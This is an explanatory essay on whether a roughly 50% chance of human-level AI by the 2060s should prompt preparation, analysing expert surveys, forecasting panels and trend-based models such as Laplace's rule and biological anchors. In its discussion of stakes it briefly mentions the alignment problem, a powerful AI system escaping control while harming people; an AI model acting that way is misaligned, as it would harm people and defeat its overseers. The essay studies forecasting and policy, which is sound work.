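# Should Policymakers and Researchers Take Seriously a 50% Chance of Human-Level AI by the 2060s?

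## The claim and the argument built on it

Human-level AI usually means a machine, or a collection of machines, that could do the whole range of work people do. Nobody knows when or whether it will exist, so researchers have estimated the chance that it will arrive by various dates. Between 2016 and 2022, several teams reached fairly similar estimates, some by surveying AI researchers and others by extrapolating trends in computing power. A common estimate was a 50% chance by about 2060, give or take a decade. A number of writers then argued that these odds, for an event this large, gave governments and researchers a reason to start preparing immediately. Judging that argument requires knowing what each forecaster was predicting, because they were not all predicting the same thing.

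### What the forecasts are about

Much of the survey evidence comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues, who surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their central term is HLMI, short for "high-level machine intelligence", though other surveyors use "human-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The fuller definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, excludes tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and instructs respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". So if a laboratory could build such machines in 2061 but businesses took another thirty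 years to install them, HLMI would still have arrived in 2061.

Grace's team asked other respondents a similar question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be automated, again whether or not anyone has done it. Respondents in 2022 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2164. One would expect the two dates to be close, since occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap.

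Transformative AI is a different kind of concept, because its definition rests on effects and leaves the abilities of the machine open. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, needed a term for the developments that would matter most to a funder. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then listed three things that would probably qualify:

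- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change
- AI that can do, unaided and at similar cost, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages (as of 2016)
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a change directly

A system could meet the first or last of these while being very bad at most of what people do. So AI could be transformative without being human-level, though human-level AI would almost certainly be transformative. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) points out that some people use "transformative" for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something much more drastic.

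### Two statements of the claim

Most people who work on this question give an arrival distribution rather than a single year. The distribution assigns a probability to each possible arrival date and to the possibility that human-level AI never arrives. The median date is the year by which the cumulative probability of arrival reaches 50%. Someone whose median date is 2061 thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never.

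One of the two best-known statements of the claim is in Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021), which put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These figures imply a little under 40 percentage points for the years between 2036 and 2060, about 17 for the next four decades, and about a third for after 2100 or never. Karnofsky also read the survey evidence of the time as implying about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. The two forecasts have the same median, but the probability by 2036 may be twice as high in the survey-based one. That difference could easily matter more than the agreement about 2060 to someone deciding what to do in the 2020s.

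The other statement is Max Roser's. Roser founded Our World in Data, an online publication on long-run global trends, and in late 2022 he wrote the article that appears there as Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023). He charted the answers of 356 experts from Grace's 2022 survey, with one line for each expert at the year when that person thought HLMI as likely as not. Half of the experts gave a date before 2061 and 90% gave one within a century. A few said never. Strictly speaking, 2061 is therefore a median of medians: half of these people had reached even odds by that year and the other half had not. Two earlier surveys, with somewhat lower bars for human-level AI, produced a similar picture. (In one, machines had only to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.)

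Roser warned that experts in a technology are not necessarily experts in predicting it, and he did not ask readers to trust the date. He drew a more modest conclusion from the surveys, that most AI researchers take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. But public debate and the decisions of major institutions, he wrote, "have not caught up with these prospects". He said that discussions of the future of the climate, the economy or political institutions often did not mention transformative AI even in a footnote.

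Many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the average forecast in February 2026 was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That forecast defines AGI as a system that meets four set conditions. But some forecasts remain closer to the 2060s. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree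 before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens.

That "if so" makes the 2050 forecast conditional on AGI arriving this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so these experts put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. They also gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, which makes the overall chance 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between those years, probably in the late 2050s.

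### The steps of the argument

Roser and Karnofsky both go from the probability to a call for preparation. Neither sets the reasoning out as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. There is a substantial probability that human-level or transformative AI will arrive within the next few decades.
2. Its arrival would have very large consequences, good or bad.
3. Preparation takes years, and it can make a difference to how things turn out.
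4. Therefore governments and researchers should give the matter some attention now.

The argument depends less on the 50% figure than one might think. In 2016 Karnofsky was prepared to claim only a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. That was enough for him to make AI risk a major priority. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't, where nobody should treat the lack of consensus as a reason to do nothing. The comparison supports calling such a risk "substantial", but it gives less support to the conclusion that one should act, because a passenger can easily take the next flight, while a government considering whether to hold back a whole technology has no such easy alternative.

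Roser's companion essay for Our World in Data, *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, describes how large the consequences could be. The risks he lists are mass unemployment, extreme concentrations of wealth and power, and the alignment problem, which is that nobody might be able to control a powerful system even while it was harming people. The benefits he lists are cleaner energy, better healthcare and relief from unpleasant work. Karnofsky describes a more specific mechanism in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He argues that for most of economic history, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when growing wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could automate scientific research would restore the loop, because resources could then buy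 more researchers directly, and standard growth models imply that output would then rise explosively.

The step about preparation is the least developed of the three. Karnofsky compares the situation to a slow-motion COVID-19 pandemic, in which institutions would have to respond to something unfamiliar and "every extra year of action is valuable". But he admits that many possible actions could make matters worse, and that it is hard to tell which.

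The argument can also fail even if each premise is true, because both premises have to be about the same event. The surveys give a probability that certain machines will be feasible, but the consequences Roser and Karnofsky describe follow mostly from people using such machines on a vast scale. Anyone who takes the date from the surveys and the stakes from the definition of transformative AI needs to explain how feasible machines would lead to those consequences, and how fast.

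### Where the critics part company

Some critics think the probability is negligible on any timescale worth planning for. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quotes, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, which was that the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky replied that he could find no systematic argument for dates that remote and that many researchers disagreed. Expert opinion in 2026 supports him, since the panel's median expert gives only a 20% chance that AGI will arrive after 2100 or never. But Ng also said he did not know how to work on the problem productively from so far away. This is an objection to the premise about preparation, and a nearer date weakens it but does not fully answer it.

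The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probability without offering a different one. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability has no authority of its own and that forecasters have no sound method for producing this kind. They are mainly criticizing estimates of whether AI will cause human extinction, not when AI will arrive. But part of the criticism also applies to arrival dates, because they think attempts to predict when AGI will arrive from the computing power of the human brain rest on very shaky assumptions.

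The same two authors are also the leading critics of the premise about consequences, or at least of the claim that they would come quickly. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025, they separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products, and they expect the economic and social effects to take decades even when invention moves fast. They accept that the effects could be large, since electricity was also a "normal" technology in their sense, but they deny that AI will arrive as a sudden shock that leaves institutions no time to adjust. The surveys leave room for this view, since Grace's respondents were told to ignore adoption. In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread of advanced AI and the supposed speed limits on its progress.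 If AI can do most research and most office work, the pace at which people took up electricity may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

Another view is that preparation can wait. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers. By analogy, people should prepare for the next stage of AI and leave the one after it to those who can see it better. The AI Futures Project rejects this reluctance to prepare for less immediate risks. How much the analogy proves depends on how long the preparations take, which can't be determined from a date alone.

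### What taking it seriously can mean

People who accept the conclusion's call for "some attention" may disagree about nearly everything else. In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky asked readers not to rush to "do something", but to take whatever steps looked robustly good and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act later. Others want governments to halt the technology. It helps to sort the possible responses by how much people would have to give up, because a probability that easily justifies a small sacrifice may fall well short of justifying a large one.

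Monitoring is the least burdensome response. It means measuring what AI systems can do, tracking their effects and periodically asking forecasters again. It compels nobody to do anything, and its advocates need to show only that human-level AI could arrive early. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the probabilities are worthless for policy, want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a first-rate goal.

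Funding research costs more, though a funder who turns out to be wrong can stop. In his case for public funding, Roser cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on the alignment problem in 2020. Corporate investment in AI that year was $153 billion, over 3,000 times the higher figure. A 10% chance of transformative AI can plausibly justify spending on alignment research on this scale, if there is also some reason to think early research will still be useful when the systems arrive. Karnofsky used his 10% estimate for this kind of decision, to help choose where a foundation should put its grants.

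A regulator or an emergency-response body needs staff, legal powers and a budget for many years, and its founders have to guess what AI systems will be able to do, when, and who will control them. In August 2026, Fist and Khan argued in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that some preparatory measures were warranted despite substantial uncertainty. They were responding to an open letter in which employees of AI companies had asked governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced systems.

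Restricting development would require the greatest sacrifice of any response, and it has considerable support. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier work. A restriction would immediately burden people who may not accept the reasons for it, but it would help only if the danger is real and the restriction works. Its advocates therefore have to establish how likely serious harm is, that the restriction would reduce it, and that this reduction would outweigh the loss of useful technology, none of which can be inferred from a median date for HLMI.

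Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to a company or private funder acting on a forecast, but they argue that when a government limits people's freedom, such as by banning the open release of AI models, legitimacy requires that it be able to justify the limit to those who bear the burden. They would rather see governments build resilience, meaning defences spread across society instead of concentrated at the AI companies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they warn that governments that neglect this ordinary work may later be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

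## How surveys of AI researchers produce the number

Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts calculated the date for human-level AI from researchers' answers, rather than asking them to name the year it would arrive. Each respondent gave three numbers, and the team fitted a curve to them. The published date is the year in which the average of all the curves reaches 50%. The team could reasonably have made several of its choices differently, and some of those choices move the date by decades.

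### The respondents and the questions

In 2016 and 2022 the team surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) calls major machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more publication venues and wrote to everyone whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 respondents from the original two conferences, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample, which suggests that widening the pool did not by itself change the answers much.

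To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to a random fraction of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI (every task) and 774 answered the one about FAOL (every occupation). Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that test respondents had earlier talked aloud while taking the survey, so the team could hear how they understood it.

People who got the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so every HLMI date from these surveys is a conditional forecast. A respondent might give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 on that assumption, but also see a 10% chance that some catastrophe will set science back far enough to rule HLMI out by then. Their overall chance would be 0.9 × 50%, or 45%. The correction is small for anyone who thinks such catastrophes unlikely. But the wording leaves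 open what counts as a disruption. A nuclear war surely would, and a worldwide ban on training large AI models might. If some respondents read it that way, their forecasts assume that governments won't intervene very strongly, which matters to a reader deciding whether governments should intervene.

The team also asked about dates in two ways. They asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was to be feasible by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A perfectly consistent forecaster's answers to both versions would fit the same probability curve.

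Respondents gave different dates depending on how the question was worded. In 2023, those asked how many years it would take for human-level AI to reach fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years ahead, in about 2040. Those asked how probable it would be after fixed numbers of years put that point 34 years ahead, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that respondents who see a list ending at 50 years take 50 years to be a sensible horizon, but the surveys don't test this, and neither version is obviously the right one.

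Framing effects can be far larger than this. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold, depending on whether the question included examples of other improbable events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Even so, rearranging the question changed their forecast by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the published date moved between 2022 and 2023. That move looks more solid than either date, because even the 2023 version of the question that produced the later date gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast.

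### From three answers to a date

Three points are not yet a distribution, so the team fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a standard curve for waiting times. It starts at zero, has a long tail on the right, and has two adjustable parameters, so it usually passes close to the three answers and not exactly through them. Write F₁(t) for the probability on the first respondent's curve that HLMI arrives within t years, F₂(t) for the next respondent's, and so on. The aggregate forecast for n respondents is the plain average:

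F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This average need not describe a typical respondent. Suppose a survey has only two respondents, Amir and Beth. Amir gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 18. Beth gives the same probabilities for 50, 100 and 180 years. At 10 years, Amir's probability is 50% and Beth's is almost zero, so the average is about 25%. The average reaches 50% at about 26 years, by which time Amir is about 99% sure that HLMI will have arrived and Beth gives it less than a 2% chance. A newspaper could accurately report that the experts' combined forecast is a 50% chance within 26 years, although neither expert's own forecast is close to that.

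The average curve reaches 10% after about six years, almost entirely because of Amir, and 90% after about 150 years, because of Beth. It rises only from 47% to 54% between years 20 and 45, so the median is very sensitive to who else takes part. Adding a third person who agrees with Amir lowers the median to about 14 years, while adding one who agrees with Beth raises it to about 70.

Actual respondents' forecasts fill the whole range between Amir's and Beth's, and no single respondent can move the date that much. But they disagree enough to produce the same effects in a milder form. The 2023 average gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the survey, and much of that 10% must have come from a minority who expected HLMI very soon. An argument based on a 10% chance, like Karnofsky's, relies on this early part of the curve, where the typical respondent's views have the least influence.

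A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never come, except by pushing the date very far out. This has little effect on the median but considerably affects the estimated chance of arrival by, say, 2150. The 95% confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around the average shows how precisely they have measured the average opinion of researchers. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger. Respondents' views had not moved closer together, and a larger sample gives no extra reason to think that they are right.

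Roser and the AI Impacts team used the same 2022 answers. Roser took the median of individual medians and got 2061, whereas the AI Impacts team averaged whole curves and got 2060. The two methods happened to give similar dates that time, but they can give different ones, as Amir and Beth show.

### What the surveys found

These are the median dates from the three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare.

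| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2016 survey, the date for HLMI was 45 years away. The date had hardly changed six years later, but then it moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and many prominent researchers signed public letters about AI safety. The shift is too large to put down to chance. A statistical test on the respondents who were shown fixed probabilities gave about a one in ten thousand chance of so large a difference if opinion had not changed.

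The researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay, and the average date for them moved only one year earlier, even though the date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier (or 48, by the FAOL measure). For 11 of the 32 tasks, the date moved later. For 15 of the 18 tasks that were already in the 2016 survey, the later surveys gave later dates than the first one had. Perhaps between 2022 and 2023 researchers had learned something about the hardest tasks that the list didn't capture. It seems at least as likely that they have little basis for a date several decades off, and that it moves with their general impression of how fast the field is going.

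An older survey supports this suspicion. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The surveys differ in population and method, so comparing them isn't a good way to identify a trend. Still, these respondents gave about the same date as those of 2023, even though they answered before nearly all of the progress that people now cite as their reason for expecting human-level AI by the 2040s.

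AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace wrote her FAQ in October 2025. The full title of the resulting paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the move towards earlier dates seems to have continued.

### Every task and every occupation

The largest anomaly in these surveys is the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, the two right-hand columns of the table, which was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Since occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or even earlier. The team assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions themselves and not from a more pessimistic or less expert group answering about occupations.

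Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without disruption, which probably explains a little of the gap. It could explain most of the gap only if respondents thought a severe and lasting breakdown of science was very likely this century.

The order of the questions is a better candidate explanation. Before the FAOL respondents gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and date that too. Someone who has just thought about the job that is hardest to automate has a particular obstacle in mind, while someone who only reads "every task" may think of typical tasks and forget the awkward ones. If so, the FAOL answers were more carefully considered, and a sceptic could fairly say that the surveys'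 best estimate is some time in the next century rather than 2060.

The team also found some evidence on the other side when it asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. A person who has worked for ten years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance implies that it needs twenty more. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area of AI, and machines can do every task only when the slowest area has reached human level. The typical area should therefore get there well before HLMI, so a median projection of 19 years is compatible with an HLMI date much later than 2047.

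Grace and colleagues report the two dates separately. Many people who cite the surveys quote only the HLMI date, which makes the forecast look earlier and more settled than it was. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Tom Adamczewski pooled both sets of answers with equal weight. He also replaced the average of the curves with the median respondent's probability at each date, which limits the influence of a few extreme views. The pooled forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski would rather people quoted the range from 2048 to 2103 than 2073 alone. Even that range doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed, since the middle half of them gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048.

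Pooling makes sense if the two questions measure the same belief equally well. If most respondents misread one of them, pooling mixes a good measurement with a bad one, and nobody knows which is which. The same survey can support a median date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which question is used or whether the two are pooled, and the data don't show which choice is right. On the pooled figures, the chance by 2065 would be around 40%, which is less than even odds but would still be a "substantial probability" of the kind the case for preparation requires. The chance by 2065 would be lower on the FAOL figures alone, although the 2023 respondents still expected it to reach 10% by 2037 on that question.

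### Whose opinions the average reflects

In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The difference went the same way in 2022 and 2023. Both groups published at the same conferences and presumably read the same papers, so it is unlikely that one had much better technical evidence. Whatever the cause, the median date depends on where the field recruits its members. If people educated in Asia wrote a larger share of machine-learning papers, the date would move earlier without anyone changing their mind.

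The number also depends on who replies. About 17% of the people the team contacted took the 2022 survey, and 15% took the 2023 one. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, and that these people might never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. A similar objection applies to dates, because people who think human-level AI is close may well find a questionnaire about it more interesting than people who think it is a fantasy do.

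Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so that researchers would have reasons to take part other than an interest in the subject. A response rate of 15% is also not unusual. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but implied a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Enthusiasts were also rare among respondents, only 7.6% of whom had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

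The team also looked up demographic details for many people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. Since they expected HLMI earlier, their lower response rate made the published date somewhat too late, whereas critics usually suspect it is too early.

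Grace's most convincing check for non-response bias concerns the danger of AI. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median was the same among people who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That result can't be extended to the forecast dates, which answer a different question. Some of what Grace reports about the 2023 survey also doesn't apply to the 2022 survey, which produced the 2060 date. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. Overall, the evidence makes a large non-response bias unlikely, but non-response could still have shifted the date by several years in either direction.

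*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who expect a line of research to lead nowhere tend to choose a different career. A higher response rate would not correct for this selection, and measuring its effect requires surveying people outside the field.

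### A panel with a wider membership

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its spring 2026 survey with its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods.

The experts' median date of 2050 holds only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The institute's own heading for this result leaves out the condition, so it is easy to come away thinking that the experts gave even odds by 2050. The overall chances are 80% of the conditional ones:

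| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their conditional median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

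This conversion is only approximate, because the panellist who gave the median answer about whether AGI will arrive may not be the one who gave the median answer about when. For example, three panellists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The real error is unlikely to be this large, because the most doubtful panellist in the example also expects AGI soonest, whereas in practice the people who are surest that AGI will come probably also expect it early. If the two rankings matched exactly, multiplying the medians would give the right answer. The institute could get the exact figure by calculating each panellist's overall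 probability and then taking the median.

A more basic problem is that the panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. The institute has a good reason to ask this way, because there is no agreed test for AGI and a forecast needs some way to be judged true or false. But a panellist who expects a system to meet the definition in 2045, and expects colleagues to argue about it for another five years, should answer 2050. The panel could also agree too soon, if an impressive product persuaded panellists who had not checked whether it could do every kind of office job.

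The institute has corrected similar wording before. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a commenter pointed out that an earlier report had given probabilities for several scenarios of AI progress, when the institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario. The institute then rewrote the result as a forecast of what panellists would say. The AGI answers are actual probabilities, but of agreement among experts.

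For these reasons, the difference between LEAP's date of 2057 and the AI Impacts date of 2047 doesn't by itself show that experts have become more cautious. LEAP leaves out physical work and followed three more years of rapid progress, both of which should make its date earlier. But it requires a commercial product and a majority of the panel, while the AI Impacts question required only that someone could build the machines and told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The two groups also have different members. LEAP's date is ten years later even though its task is in some ways easier, which suggests how much these details can matter.

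The same panellists also rated how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, using a scale on which electricity counts as a technology of the century and agriculture as a technology of the millennium. On average, they thought an effect like that of electricity the most likely, at 35%, and gave 24% to one like that of agriculture and 11% to something greater still, comparable to the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of something close to what Karnofsky calls transformative AI by 2040, while the same panel's overall chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20%. Some of the difference may arise because the first figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the second comes from medians. But many of these experts may also expect AI to transform society before most of them would call it AGI. If so, a government that plans around the AGI date will prepare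 too late for that transformation.

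## Estimates from models and historical trends

Some forecasters have tried to depend less on opinion by calculating a date for human-level AI from things they can measure. They have used the number of years that have passed without anyone building it, the price of computation, the growth of the world economy and, most recently, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. These calculations still rely on judgement, mostly in one or two assumptions, and the date is usually very sensitive to those.

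### Years without success

The simplest calculation uses only the fact that people have been trying to build human-level AI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and haven't succeeded. The rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to calculate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the outset that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To get the chance of m more failures in a row, multiply the terms for each year together. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves:

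(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The years from 1956 to 2026 count as 70 failures, so the rule gives a 67% chance (71/106) of 35 more failures and a 33% chance of success by 2061. The chance of success reaches 50% after 71 more years, in 2097. The rule always puts this median date about as far in the future as the start date is in the past, so each year of failure moves it two years later. In 1991, the rule would have given a median of 2027.

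In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 and then rejected the result. He objected to the assumption that every value for the chance of success per trial is equally likely at the outset, because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month.

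Decades of failure have only partly corrected the early optimism of Laplace's rule. Under the rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But a sensible person in 1956 already had another reason for doubt, since projects of this kind take a long time.

Starting too optimistic can make a forecaster too pessimistic later. Replying to readers of Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, Davidson imagined someone who in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise used Laplace's rule. By 2020, the failure to build AGI would have made this person more than 90% sure that it was impossible, leaving less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. If the same person had started with a 1% chance of success in the first year instead of 50%, the failure would have been much less surprising. The chance that AGI was impossible would have risen only to 29%, and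 the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 6.3%.

Davidson therefore kept the trials but chose the chance of success on the first one by comparing AGI with past projects. If that chance is 1/N, then in the version he prefers, the chance of m more failures after n failures is:

(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives a 91% chance (369/404) that the 35 years after 2026 also pass without AGI. That leaves a 9% chance of AGI by 2061, about a quarter of what Laplace's rule gives. The whole difference comes from the choice of N, which is a guess about the chance of success in 1956.

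That guess rests on four reference classes, or sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to be informative. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists them: technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, technologies that such fields were pursuing in 2020 and might transform society, earlier technologies that did transform work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. Davidson found 11 examples of the first class, with a median of 75 years to completion. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

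Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial. Counting each calendar year as a trial gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers gives 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system gives 15%. These figures are higher because both quantities were growing fast, so each year contained many trials. Davidson weighted the three definitions equally, assigned 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100. Karnofsky gives the central figure for 2060 as 13%.

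These numbers are much lower than the survey medians, but Davidson didn't offer them as a complete forecast. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and learned each year only how much researchers had put into AI and whether AGI existed yet. His estimates therefore don't account for any AI system short of AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the omission probably makes them too low.

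Davidson's calculation is more useful against the common sceptical argument that a field which has failed for so long will presumably go on failing. In his framework, past failures alone can't bring the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A much lower figure requires having thought, before research started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### The price of enough computation

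Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used the evidence that Davidson left out. Her biological anchors model takes the human brain as a guide to how large an AI system would have to be, and asks when someone will be able to afford to train one. It predicts transformative AI, and works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a system of about the brain's size to do the hardest things people do.
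2. Estimate how quickly chips are getting cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms are reducing the amount of computation needed.
3. Estimate how much the biggest spender will be willing to pay in each future year.
4. Find the year in which the price comes within the budget.

Because nobody knows the answer to the first step, the model uses a wide range of possible requirements, which produces a range of dates.

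Suppose, to take invented round numbers, that the requirement is a million times the largest training run so far, which is about 20 doublings. If chips, algorithms and budgets each contribute one doubling every three years, together they contribute one a year, and the date is 20 years away. If budgets stop growing after ten years, the last ten doublings take 15 years and the date is 25 years away. If the estimated requirement is a thousand times too low, that adds another ten doublings, but these delay the date by only 15 more years because chips and algorithms are still improving exponentially.

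The estimated requirement can be wrong by far more than that. Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed one reason in a 2023 written dialogue, also called *AI Timelines*. Nobody knew how long the training tasks would have to be. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, whereas someone running a company may wait months. If an AI system had to learn mostly from long tasks, each training example could take a million times as much computation.

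Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought that a system could learn nearly everything from short examples. He suggested 100 trillion of them, plus 100 million tasks of a million seconds each. If a short example lasts about a second, adding the long tasks only doubles the amount of training. Training on 100 trillion long tasks would take a million times as much as the short examples alone.

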